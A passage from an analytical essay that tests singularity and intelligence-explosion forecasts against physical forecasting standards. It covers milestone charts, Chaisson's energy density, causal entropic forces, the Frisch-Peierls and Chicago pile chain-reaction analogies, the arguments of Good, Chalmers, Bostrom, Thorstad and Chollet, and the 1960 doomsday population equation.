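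This could produce the chart even if nothing were accelerating. Suppose that important events happen at a steady rate, and that the chance of anyone remembering one is inversely proportional to its age. Then ten times as many events happened between 100 and 1,000 years ago as between 10 and 100 years ago, but each is about a tenth as likely to make the list. The two spans therefore contribute about the same number of events.

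Even so, we know from dated tools and phones that history has accelerated. Toolmakers produced much the same stone handaxes for over a million years, whereas a phone from 2006 already looks antique. The milestone chart adds little to this evidence because it would look much the same whether or not history had accelerated, and the date at which it reaches infinity depends mostly on when its author was writing.

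### Do independent lists agree for a better reason?

Defenders of the charts reply that people working separately have found the same pattern. Kurzweil made this point in his 2005 book by plotting fifteen lists together, though most were Modis's own or came from Modis's sources. Korotayev has a better case, because Modis, in Geneva, and Panov, in Moscow, did not know of each other's work. The versions he compares share no sources, and Panov relied mainly on Russian scientists. They also chose different events. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match closely.

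Korotayev says he had serious doubts about both lists, including how their authors chose and dated the events. He began to take them seriously when nearly the same equation fitted both. The exponents were 1.003 and 1.01, the constants 2.1 and 1.9, and the dates 2029 and 2027.

Similar choices of events can explain all three similarities. Any list of events spread evenly on a logarithmic scale gives an exponent close to 1. The constant depends on the number of events per tenfold span, and both men chose between two and three on average, perhaps because a list of 20 to 30 items is a convenient length. The dates are close together because both men were writing shortly after 2000. Their independent sources rule out copying, but recent events could still have looked more important to both men because they were looking back from the same time.

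The disagreement over events further weakens the case for a single law. If a real process produced turning points at definite times, independent observers should tend to find the same ones, as two astronomers record the same eclipses. Modis and Panov agree much better on the spacing than on the events, as we should expect if the spacing came from them rather than from a real process.

Modis himself has conceded that fading memory alone could explain the exponential pattern. When an acquaintance told him that Facebook was as important as the internet, he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. He answers that people remember the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the period since the Renaissance, too short a time for anyone to have forgotten a major event.

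That answers the worry about lost events, but not about how he groups the ones that survive. His updated study starts with 128 events, including 25 supplied by ChatGPT, and sorts them into time bins that get geometrically wider towards the past. He then takes one canonical milestone from each cluster in the resulting graph. Such bins tend to space the milestones evenly on a logarithmic scale before he fits any curve to them.

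A better test would fix the selection rule in advance and apply it to histories written in different centuries. If the fitted date stayed near 2030 whatever the year of writing, the chart would reflect something about history itself. If the date moved with the year of writing, as Schmidhuber's imaginary historians suggest, the chart would reflect the historians' perspective.

*The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005) includes a small test of this kind. A blogger complained that one of Kurzweil's charts stopped about thirty years before the present, extended the line to the previous month, and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that extending a log-log plot is not valid, because its time axis cannot run into the future, and that the chart only shows that things have accelerated in the past. He was right about the axis, but his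 answer means the chart cannot supply a forecast.

### Energy per kilogram

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures a physical quantity instead of choosing events. The quantity is energy rate density, the power flowing through a system divided by its mass. He thinks it tracks complexity, because systems such as stars, plants and cities need a continuous flow of energy to stay organised. The table gives his values in watts per kilogram, converted from ergs per second per gram.

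| System | Approximate energy rate density (watts per kilogram) |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00005 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Earth's air and surface ocean | 0.0075 |
| Plants | 0.09 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Modern society | 50 |

Dividing the Sun's power output (3.8 × 10^26 watts) by its mass (2 × 10^30 kilograms) confirms the second value, about 0.0002 watts per kilogram. The Sun is enormous but burns slowly for its size, and a person uses roughly ten thousand times as much power per kilogram. The table lists the systems in roughly the order in which they arose, so the measure has risen about a millionfold over the history of the universe.

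Chaisson therefore has a well-defined quantity, which Kurzweil and Modis lack, but the rise still depends on some of his choices. For society, he divides the power that people use by the mass of the people, even though much of that power runs through buildings, roads and machines. In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (2020), Emily Elhacham and colleagues estimate that everything people have made has a mass of about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Dividing the same power by that mass gives less than 0.02 watts per kilogram, which ranks society below plants.

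A household kettle also breaks the trend. If it draws two kilowatts and weighs a kilogram, it reaches 2,000 watts per kilogram, more than a hundred times the value for a brain. Chaisson can answer that he is describing a broad trend across classes of system, which exceptions do not refute, but then it is hard to know which observation would refute it. The measure is also a poor guide to machine intelligence, since engineers try to get more computing out of each watt.

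In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, his chapter in the 2013 Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, he accepts that change has accelerated and that our machines now rank with brains and societies on his scale. But he does not conclude that a unique singularity is coming. Galaxies, stars, life and brains each brought a jump to a new level of complexity, and he sees no reason why the next jump should matter more. He also regards cosmic evolution as undirected and unpredictable.

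This conclusion fits his data, in which nothing goes to infinity or makes the present century special. Each of his values could be wrong and can be measured again. But he gives no equation for how they change over time, so they can't be used to make a forecast.

### Entropy as a source of intelligence

In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) look for a physical cause of intelligent behaviour. They start from entropic forces, which are well established. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules have many more ways to be tangled than to be straight. Random jostling therefore tends to tangle them, and we feel this as a force.

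The two authors apply the same idea to possible futures. Their formula is

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at X = X₀

Here X₀ is the present state of the system and τ is how far into the future its possible paths extend. S_c is the causal path entropy, which is high when many different paths over the time τ are about equally likely. ∇ marks the direction in which that entropy rises fastest, and T_c sets the strength of the force. The force therefore drives a system towards states from which many different futures are open. The entropy equals minus Boltzmann's constant times the sum, over all paths, of each path's probability multiplied by the logarithm of that probability.

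They tested the formula in four simulations. In one, a particle in a box moved to the centre, the place farthest from the walls. In another, a cart swung its hanging pole upright and balanced it there, since an upright pole can easily fall to any other angle.

The other two simulations imitate tests of animal intelligence. In one, a large disc could not fit into a tube that held a small disc. The large disc knocked a third disc into the tube, which freed the small one. The paper compares this to tool use in chimpanzees and crows. In the other, two discs in separate compartments had to pull both ends of a string at the same time to bring an object within reach. They lined up and pushed down together, although the force acted on each of them independently.

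The results are striking for such a short formula, and the authors suggest that it might be the basis of a universal model of adaptive behaviour, with uses in cosmology, economics and biology. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* went further and presented the theory as an explanation of how a world-dominating superintelligence might arise. In Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*, Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute gave an outside view, calling the paper provocative and "not science as usual".

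In *Comment* (2013), the physicist Hilbert Kappen found that the formula gives zero force for a system that moves in small time steps with random noise of the same size everywhere. The entropy of the system's possible paths is the sum of the entropy added at each step, which depends only on the noise. Every starting point therefore has the same path entropy, so no direction leads to a higher value. By Kappen's reading, the four simulations use this kind of noise, so the formula cannot explain what happened in them.

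He looked for ways around the result. If time is continuous, the entropy becomes infinite, and the usual remedy is to measure it relative to some reference motion, which the paper does not specify. Walls that absorbed the particle could create a force, but the paper's walls reflect it. The proof may also fail if some of the moving parts are hidden, which might rescue the tool and cooperation puzzles but not the box or the pole. In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, another physicist, Canessa (2013), judged the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

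In *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything*, a 2013 New Yorker article, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to both the physics and the psychology of the theory. The blog post *Causal Entropic Force!* (2014) quotes their summary of it, in which a particle in a box moves to the middle to keep its options open. They pointed out that inanimate objects do not behave like this. Air, for example, spreads throughout a room and does not gather at the centre. They also argued that intelligence often means giving options up. An ape that prefers grapes to cucumber takes the grapes, and people who marry close off other possibilities on purpose.

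The air in the room refutes the formula as a general law of nature, but the formula may still be useful as a rule for designing agents. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an agent could estimate the force by sampling possible futures from a learned model of its world. The force would then come from the agent's software rather than from physics. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) offers another interpretation, in which the formula describes what an observer knows. On this reading, an observer who treats all of an animal's future paths as equally likely can work out which choice it will probably make now.

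Neither use would show how fast machines will improve. The experimenter chooses the strength of the push and the length of the look-ahead. Nothing in the formula increases them, so solving the tube puzzle does not make the disc any better at puzzles.

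## Is there a mechanism, as there is in a nuclear chain reaction?

Good's argument contains a loop, because a machine that designs machines could design a better version of itself. Supporters of the argument often compare this loop to a nuclear chain reaction, which physicists understood well enough to forecast an explosion before anyone had produced one.

### How a chain reaction grows

When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split, or fission, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of those neutrons escape from the material or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split, and the rest cause further fissions. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes.

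Suppose that 1,000 nuclei split at the start. If k is 0.9, the next round has 900 fissions and the one after that 810, and the reaction dies out after about 10,000 fissions in all. If k is 1, every round has 1,000. If k is 1.1, the number per round grows to 1,100, then 1,210, and passes a million after 73 rounds.

With k = 2, a single fission leads to 2^80, or about 1.2 × 10^24, fissions in the eightieth round. Adding the earlier rounds gives 2.4 × 10^24, slightly fewer than the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235. Together, these fissions release as much energy as about 18,000 tons of TNT, and 99.9% of it comes from the last ten rounds.

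To know whether this is an explosion, we also need to know how long each round takes, called the generation time, and how long the material holds together before it blows apart and lets the neutrons escape.

### The forecast of 1940

In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, used this reasoning to forecast a nuclear explosion five years before the first one. They considered a sphere of pure uranium-235. Neutrons arise throughout the sphere but escape only through its surface, so a larger sphere loses a smaller share of them. At some critical radius k reaches 1, and any larger sphere can explode.

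Peierls published a formula for the critical size in 1939. According to *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025), he put no numbers into it because physicists knew the relevant quantities only roughly. In 1940 he and Frisch took the number of neutrons per fission, 2.3, from two independent measurements. They also needed the fission cross-section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron. Nobody had measured it for fast neutrons hitting uranium-235, so they argued from simple theory that almost every collision would cause fission, and assumed a value of 10^-23 square centimetres. A neutron would then travel 2.6 centimetres on average before a collision. They put the critical radius at 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres, which gives a sphere of about 600 grams.

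They also explained why earlier proposals would not have worked as bombs. Those designs used water to slow the neutrons down, which takes so long that the reaction needs at least 10^-4 seconds to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). By then the hot uranium would have burst its container and expanded, and the blast would be no stronger than that of an ordinary explosive. With fast neutrons, the same growth takes about 4 × 10^-9 seconds. For the energy released before expansion stops the reaction, they gave a rough formula:

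E = 0.2M(r²/τ²)(√(r/r₀) - 1)

Here M is the mass of uranium, r the radius of the sphere, r₀ the critical radius and τ the time the reaction takes to grow by a factor of e. For a 4.7-kilogram sphere with twice the critical radius, they calculated an energy equivalent to roughly 10,000 tons of TNT, about a tenth of what complete fission would release.

Frisch and Peierls badly underestimated the critical mass. Reed gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, 77 times their figure, and blames the cross-section they used. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, likewise traces the error to a conjectured cross-section that was far too high. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) is harsher. It puts the assumed value at twenty times the one known in 1940 and objects that the two physicists also ignored neutron scattering. The critical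 mass varies inversely with the cube of the cross-section, so assuming twice the true value makes the calculated mass eight times too small.

The conclusion held because it did not depend on the exact mass. In pure uranium-235, each fission releases more than two neutrons and few are lost to other nuclei, so k exceeds 1 in any sphere that is large enough. The cross-section only determines how large the sphere must be. Frisch and Peierls estimated that 100,000 separation tubes could produce 100 grams a day. At that rate, 600 grams would take six days and 46 kilograms about fifteen months. A government at war could wait that long. In their less technical summary, they predicted a blast equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite, and the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima released about fifteen times as much energy.

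One essential parameter was a guess, so the memorandum only partly meets the requirement of independent measurement. It was still a physical forecast, because the mechanism was known, other physicists could measure the parameter, and the main conclusion held across a wide range of possible values.

### The Chicago pile

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) compares AI with the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started on 2 December 1942 in a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, would reach 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers. As the team withdrew the last control rod in stages, he predicted that the radiation would rise and level off. When k is below 1, stray neutrons keep restarting the reaction, and the radiation settles at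 1/(1 - k) times the level they would produce alone, which is 100 times for a k of 0.99 and 1,000 times for 0.999. Before the final withdrawal, Fermi announced that this time the radiation would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, with k at 1.0006.

Yudkowsky infers that a process made of small, regular steps can still change its behaviour abruptly. It would have been wrong to assume that a pile with 57 layers would behave much like one with 56, and it might be wrong in the same way to expect the next AI system to resemble the last. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* distinguishes this change in a single pile, from almost inert to highly reactive, from the sudden jump in the power of weapons. In the analogy, a collection of intelligence might change as the pile did once each improvement sets off enough others.

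Yudkowsky calls the analogy "inexact". A uranium pile repeats the same reaction, but an AI cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so it has to invent a new one each time. Discoveries also differ so much that they are hard to count in a common unit. He suggests that we might still ask about an AI's average multiplication factor, but gives no value for it. One reader objected that Fermi had a model with a precise prediction, while Yudkowsky offered only general warnings that other people's models might fail. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the returns from using intelligence to produce more intelligence as a set of open questions.

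*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the story to argue for caution. Fermi avoided a disaster because he understood the reaction, and the supplement concedes that we are "very, very far" from modelling AI even a fraction as well. Tested theory can also leave something out. The Castle Bravo thermonuclear test had three times the expected yield because its designers wrongly thought that one form of lithium in the fuel would not react. This uncertainty may be a good reason to slow down, but it does not show that k for AI is above 1, or will be.

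The supplement also puts the margin between a useful reactor and one that explodes at 0.65%. Roughly that share of neutrons come late, from decaying fragments, and they slow the reaction enough for people to control it. At a k of 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 rounds, so each round in Chicago lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Without the late neutrons, a round would have taken about a thousandth of a second, and the radiation would have doubled roughly every second. A reactor past the 0.65% margin can wreck itself, but it is not a nuclear bomb, for the reason Frisch and Peierls gave about slow neutrons.

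Neutrons also don't change the pile's design, so k stays nearly constant until the pile heats up. In an intelligence explosion, the systems being improved also do the designing, so k could rise or fall with every round.

### Good's argument as premises

Good's argument needs the following steps, although he stated only the first three.

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
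2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design a better machine than people can, and so a better one than itself.
4. Each successor can do the same in turn.
5. The gains do not shrink so quickly that they add up to a limited total.
6. The rounds are short enough for the growth to count as an explosion.

The third step follows only if "people" means the same thing throughout. Good compares the machine with any single person, but large teams build AI systems, and a machine could surpass every member of a team without surpassing the team. Supporters can repair the argument by adding that software can be copied, so many copies of the machine could run at once.

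The fourth, that the process can be repeated, is a separate assumption. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord describes it as implicit in Good's argument. But repetition does not guarantee a runaway. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016), a computer scientist, imagines a machine that improves itself forever, with each gain half the size of the one before. If the first gain is 50%, the next adds 25% of the original level, the next 12.5%, and the machine never quite doubles its intelligence. All of Good's stated premises could be true of this machine, so he was wrong to say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

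### Chalmers and the missing k

Chalmers's 2010 version is more careful. He argues that human-level AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, which will lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He allows that some things could prevent this. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) says these include disasters, deliberate prevention and diminishing returns. Both men think the most likely obstacle is that people will choose not to go ahead.

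Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis to get from one generation to the next. Under this thesis, an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, so a generation that is 10% more intelligent than its predecessor can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself.

This premise plays the role that k plays in a nuclear chain reaction. For AI, we can define k as the percentage gain in one generation divided by the percentage gain in the generation before. The proportionality thesis is then the claim that k is at least 1 at every level. The table shows how much the outcome depends on k, given a starting intelligence of 1 and a first gain of 10%.

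| Generations | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 134 |
| 50 | 2.6 | 117 | about 9 × 10^19 |

In the first column, intelligence levels off below 2.7 times its starting value, no matter how many generations follow. Chalmers needs only the middle column, where intelligence grows exponentially from one generation to the next. The growth rate per year depends on how long each generation takes.

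The percentage gains in intelligence depend on the scale used to measure it, a difficulty that does not arise with a chain reaction, where we can count fissions. Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear growth if we measure intelligence logarithmically. Three machines that score 10, 100 and 1,000 on one scale score 1, 2 and 3 on a logarithmic one. On the first scale, each score is ten times the one before, so the percentage gains are equal and k is 1. On the second, the gains are 100% and 50%, so k is 0.5, although the machines are the same. The proportionality thesis is therefore neither definitely true nor definitely false until someone specifies the scale.

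Chalmers's one piece of evidence is the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing helped to design the computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that a single example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, cannot show that gains will remain proportionate over many generations. The example also relies on treating intelligence and design ability as the same thing, when some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

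Chalmers can answer the second criticism by tracking design ability instead of intelligence throughout. But Thorstad observes that the example then no longer fits, because Turing's machines could not design anything. So although they were an impressive product of the loop's first round, they could not start a second.

Walsh similarly argues that a machine learning system that gets better at recognising speech does not thereby get better at improving learning algorithms. That was a fair description of AI in 2016. The gap has narrowed now that language models can write research software, but skill at a task is still different from skill at improving learning algorithms, and the self-improvement loop depends on skill at improving the algorithms.

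### Can anyone measure Bostrom's two terms?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replaces the constant proportion with a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is design effort weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. If effort grows in proportion to the machine's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also considers a case in which recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. Intelligence then grows hyperbolically and, with the numbers he chose, reaches infinity after 18 months.

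The formula cannot be false, because recalcitrance is defined as effort divided by progress. Electrical resistance is defined similarly, as voltage divided by current. But Georg Ohm discovered that this ratio stays the same in a metal wire when the voltage changes, so measuring it at one voltage lets us predict the current at another. Nobody has found a comparable regularity in recalcitrance.

Researchers can partly measure optimization power independently of results by counting staff, salaries and computing time. The quality of research is harder to measure this way, because we usually judge it by its results, which the formula is meant to predict. Recalcitrance has no independent measure. We can calculate it afterwards from effort and progress, but to make a forecast we would need to know how it will change at levels of intelligence that no machine has reached.

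Bostrom tries to fill this gap with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He supposes that AI doubles in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance falls as he describes. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep it going increased eighteenfold.

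That objection is weaker than it looks, because transistor counts rose about three millionfold over the same period, at one doubling every two years, and so the effort per added transistor still fell by a factor of more than 100,000. That fall is smaller than Bostrom's rule requires, but in his model it would still produce faster-than-exponential growth.

Thorstad's better objection is that transistors do not measure intelligence. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence rose by a fixed amount with each doubling of transistors, the effort per unit of intelligence increased eighteenfold, and the same model predicts growth slower than exponential. The historical record supports either conclusion, depending on how intelligence is measured. The formula therefore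 does not yet have the independently measured parameters that a physical forecast needs.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that the gains would keep up. The first is that sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence. He is right that supporters of an intelligence explosion have to provide a mechanism and numbers. Frisch and Peierls did so in 1940, when the claim that a few kilograms of metal could destroy a city also sounded extraordinary.

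His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. In agriculture, rich countries raised research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

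The best reply is that better AI could produce more AI research, whereas better drugs do not produce more drug researchers. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad answers that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of improvement. Both points are correct, and which effect is larger has to be settled by measuring the returns to research.

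He also warns that growth in computing power may not bring comparable growth in intelligence. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements in performance.

The choice of scale matters here too. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Weather forecast accuracy isn't measured on such a scale. But neither measure shows how much AI research a given amount of computing can do, which is the number that matters for the feedback loop.

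Thorstad's remaining two reasons are physical constraints and bottlenecks. Limits such as heat and the size of atoms must eventually stop the growth, but they do not by themselves show that it will stop early. Bottlenecks could slow it sooner. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the last tenth does not speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. For AI, the slow tenth might be building chip factories or generating electricity. A supporter can reply that a tenfold speed-up would still be dramatic, and that researchers would look for ways around the slow part. Here again, someone has to measure how large the slow part is.

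### Chollet's bottlenecks

Bottlenecks are central to François Chollet's 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argues that self-improving systems are common and do not explode. For example, better factory robots make better robots, and rich investors have more to invest. When one part of such a system improves, another part holds the system back, or an opposing process arises. In *François Chollet*, a clip from an AI Podcast interview, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real and that any kind of problem-solving can be accelerated, but he expects the bottleneck to move elsewhere.

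Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) answers the essay point by point. He notes that a nuclear weapon is also a positive feedback loop, and that fast loops are not harmless just because slow ones exist. He also rejects Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, because the world economy has done so despite many bottlenecks. The example refutes the general claim, but the economy takes decades to double, so its growth gives no reason to expect AI to grow much faster.

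Frisch and Peierls faced a version of Chollet's objection. A slow-neutron bomb fails because heat from the reaction drives the uranium apart and ends the reaction, which is the sort of counter-reaction Chollet describes. The same effect stops a fast-neutron bomb, but only after the bomb has released as much energy as thousands of tons of TNT. Feedback and bottlenecks can therefore both be real, and the outcome depends on which acts sooner. Frisch and Peierls could estimate both times. For AI, the two times are the generation time of research and the time it takes for shortages of chips, power or data to take effect.

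Chollet's other main argument is that designing AI takes a whole civilisation, with its books, tools and thousands of specialists, so a single machine of superhuman intelligence could not build its successor alone, just as no single person could. He adds that exceptionally clever people do not gain exceptional power over the world.

Yudkowsky replies that the differences in intelligence between people are very small compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees, so the achievements of the cleverest person do not show the limits of intelligence. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go from scratch in three days and showed that one system can surpass a civilisation's accumulated knowledge in at least one field. But Go has fixed rules, and the program could quickly play millions of games against itself. An AI researcher has to run experiments, which take time and use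 scarce computing power.

Chollet and Yudkowsky come closest to agreement on science, which Chollet considers the nearest thing we have to a self-improving AI. He argues that physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, although the later scientists had better tools and more knowledge. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent progress has been linear but blames human institutions and human brains, because every new scientist has to learn the subject from the beginning and nobody can copy what a colleague knows. Thorstad accepts a little of this but thinks the main cause is that the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them. If he is right, AI researchers given ever more computing power and copies of themselves should also find that each advance takes more work than the last. If Yudkowsky is right, much of the slowdown should disappear once researchers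 can share everything they know.

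## Do the growth curves of human history point to a singularity?

The loop that Thorstad and Yudkowsky disagree about ran for thousands of years of human history. People produced ideas, such as better ploughs and crops, which fed more people, who produced more ideas. In 1960 three researchers fitted an equation to world population growth and calculated that the population would reach infinity in November 2026. We can now compare their forecast with the outcome.

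### The doomsday equation

Animal populations usually grow more slowly as they get crowded, because their members compete for food. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people might be different. People can communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might do better than a smaller one. The three, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

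dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

Here t is the date, and a and k are constants. The solution is the hyperbola N = K/(T - t)^k, where K is another constant and T is the date at which N becomes infinite. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and chose the constants that brought the curve closest to them:

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 - t)^0.99

The estimates typically differ from this curve by about 7%. Because k is almost 1, doubling the population also doubles its percentage growth rate, and each doubling takes about half the time left before T.

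The date 2026.87 is Friday, 13 November 2026. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was hardly a serious prediction. The economist Michael Kremer thinks the conclusion itself was "presumably in jest". The table compares the formula with the actual population, using figures for 1960 and 1990 from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
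|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | about 7.8 |
| 1 January 2026 | 205 | about 8.3 |
| 13 November 2026 | no finite value | about 8.3 |

The formula did surprisingly well at first. In 1990 it was about 6% too low, no worse than its typical error on the data it was based on. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date. The population fell behind soon afterwards.

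The curve's failure was visible in the growth rate at least a decade before the population itself fell behind. The formula implies growth of 1.6% a year in the mid-1960s and 2.4% in the mid-1980s. In Kremer's figures, the population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s but only 1.8% in the 1980s.

In any case, the formula could not have held until 2026. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America with one of the highest birth rates on record, grew by about 4% a year between 1880 and 1950. The formula requires the whole world to grow faster than that from 2002 onwards. By January 2026, the population would have to double in just over five months, which is shorter than a pregnancy. In chain-reaction terms, the formula requires the generation time to keep shrinking, which doesn't happen with human generations.

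Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that their date was stable. They wrote that with the same equation and the evidence available at the time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, the equation would have an advantage over the milestone charts, whose singularities tend to fall soon after the charts were made.

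They did not show their calculations, and the claim depends heavily on the ancient estimates. Kremer's table gives a population of 170 million in the year 1 and 220 million in 800. A hyperbola through those two points, with k equal to 1, reaches infinity in about 3500. Replacing the second point with 545 million in 1600 moves the date to about 2325, and using 900 million in 1800 moves it to about 2220. The predicted date does not simply move later with the year of the forecast, but it is much less stable than the paper claimed.

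### More people, more ideas

The 1960 paper had only a loose explanation for its curve. Kremer supplied a proper model, which starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a larger population improves technology faster:

growth rate of technology = gP

Here P is the population and g measures how inventive each person is. In the model, output is AP^α, where A is the level of technology and α is less than 1. Better technology raises output, but each extra worker adds less than the one before because land is limited.

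Kremer then adds the assumption made famous by Thomas Malthus, that population grows until income per person is back at a fixed level. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. Combining these steps gives

growth rate of population = gP/(1 - α)

so the growth rate is proportional to the population, as in von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1.

Kremer tested this against estimates of world population going back to one million BC. Across 37 periods, population grew about half a percentage point a year faster for each additional billion people. The fitted growth rate at zero population was also close to zero, as the model predicts.

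That pattern could have other causes, so he also looked for populations that had developed separately. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas at the end of the ice age cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If larger populations invent more, the largest region should have pulled ahead. In 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's, although a much larger share of its land was habitable. Its people lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and fire-making. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that if population made no difference, the five regions would have had a 1 in 120 chance of ending up in order of size.

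This is better evidence than another growth curve, because it tests the cause. But five regions are a small sample, and large landmasses also had more plants and animals worth domesticating, which the geographer Jared Diamond considers a major reason for their lead. The model also fits the numbers less well than the ranking. To reproduce the density of the Old World, Kremer needed a feedback about six times as strong as the one he had estimated from world population. He suggests that the early population figures may be too low or the model too simple.

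### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Kremer's simple model also reaches infinity at a finite date. His fuller version does not, because it allows births to respond to income. As technology improves faster, population growth cannot keep up, and people become richer. Extra income speeds up population growth when people are poor, but richer parents have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and partly because they invest more in each child's education. Growth then slows without famine or environmental collapse.

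Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news article, explains that world population soared because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, not because parents chose to have more. Once fewer children died, families became smaller, especially as contraception and city life spread. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline.

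Von Foerster and colleagues had similarly recommended that societies build a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. According to IBTimes UK, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then. Some governments, most notably China's, tried to force birth rates down, but rates also fell in many countries that used no such controls.

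The subtitle of the 1960 paper made the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years. Growth later departed from that pattern, so strictly speaking the forecast was not wrong. But the equation did not account for why parents have children, so no one could use it to predict how long the pattern would last.

### Two later dates, 2052 and 2047

Three decades after population growth had peaked, the geophysicists Johansen and Sornette still found a singularity in the data. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), they first fitted a simple hyperbola-like curve to population since the year 0, which put the singularity in 2078. They then added waves that get shorter as the singularity approaches, each lasting roughly a third as long as the one before. Physicists have found such waves in materials that are about to break.

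Johansen and Sornette's best fit with waves gave 2056, and a second fit gave 2079. They refitted the data with some of the first or last points removed and settled on 2052, give or take ten years. The fit that stopped in 1970 did not match the others, so the date depends on including some years in which growth was already slowing. They also concede that the population figures for past centuries were generated by statistical models. Their formula has seven adjustable constants, enough to fit a short, smooth series closely whether or not the waves are real.

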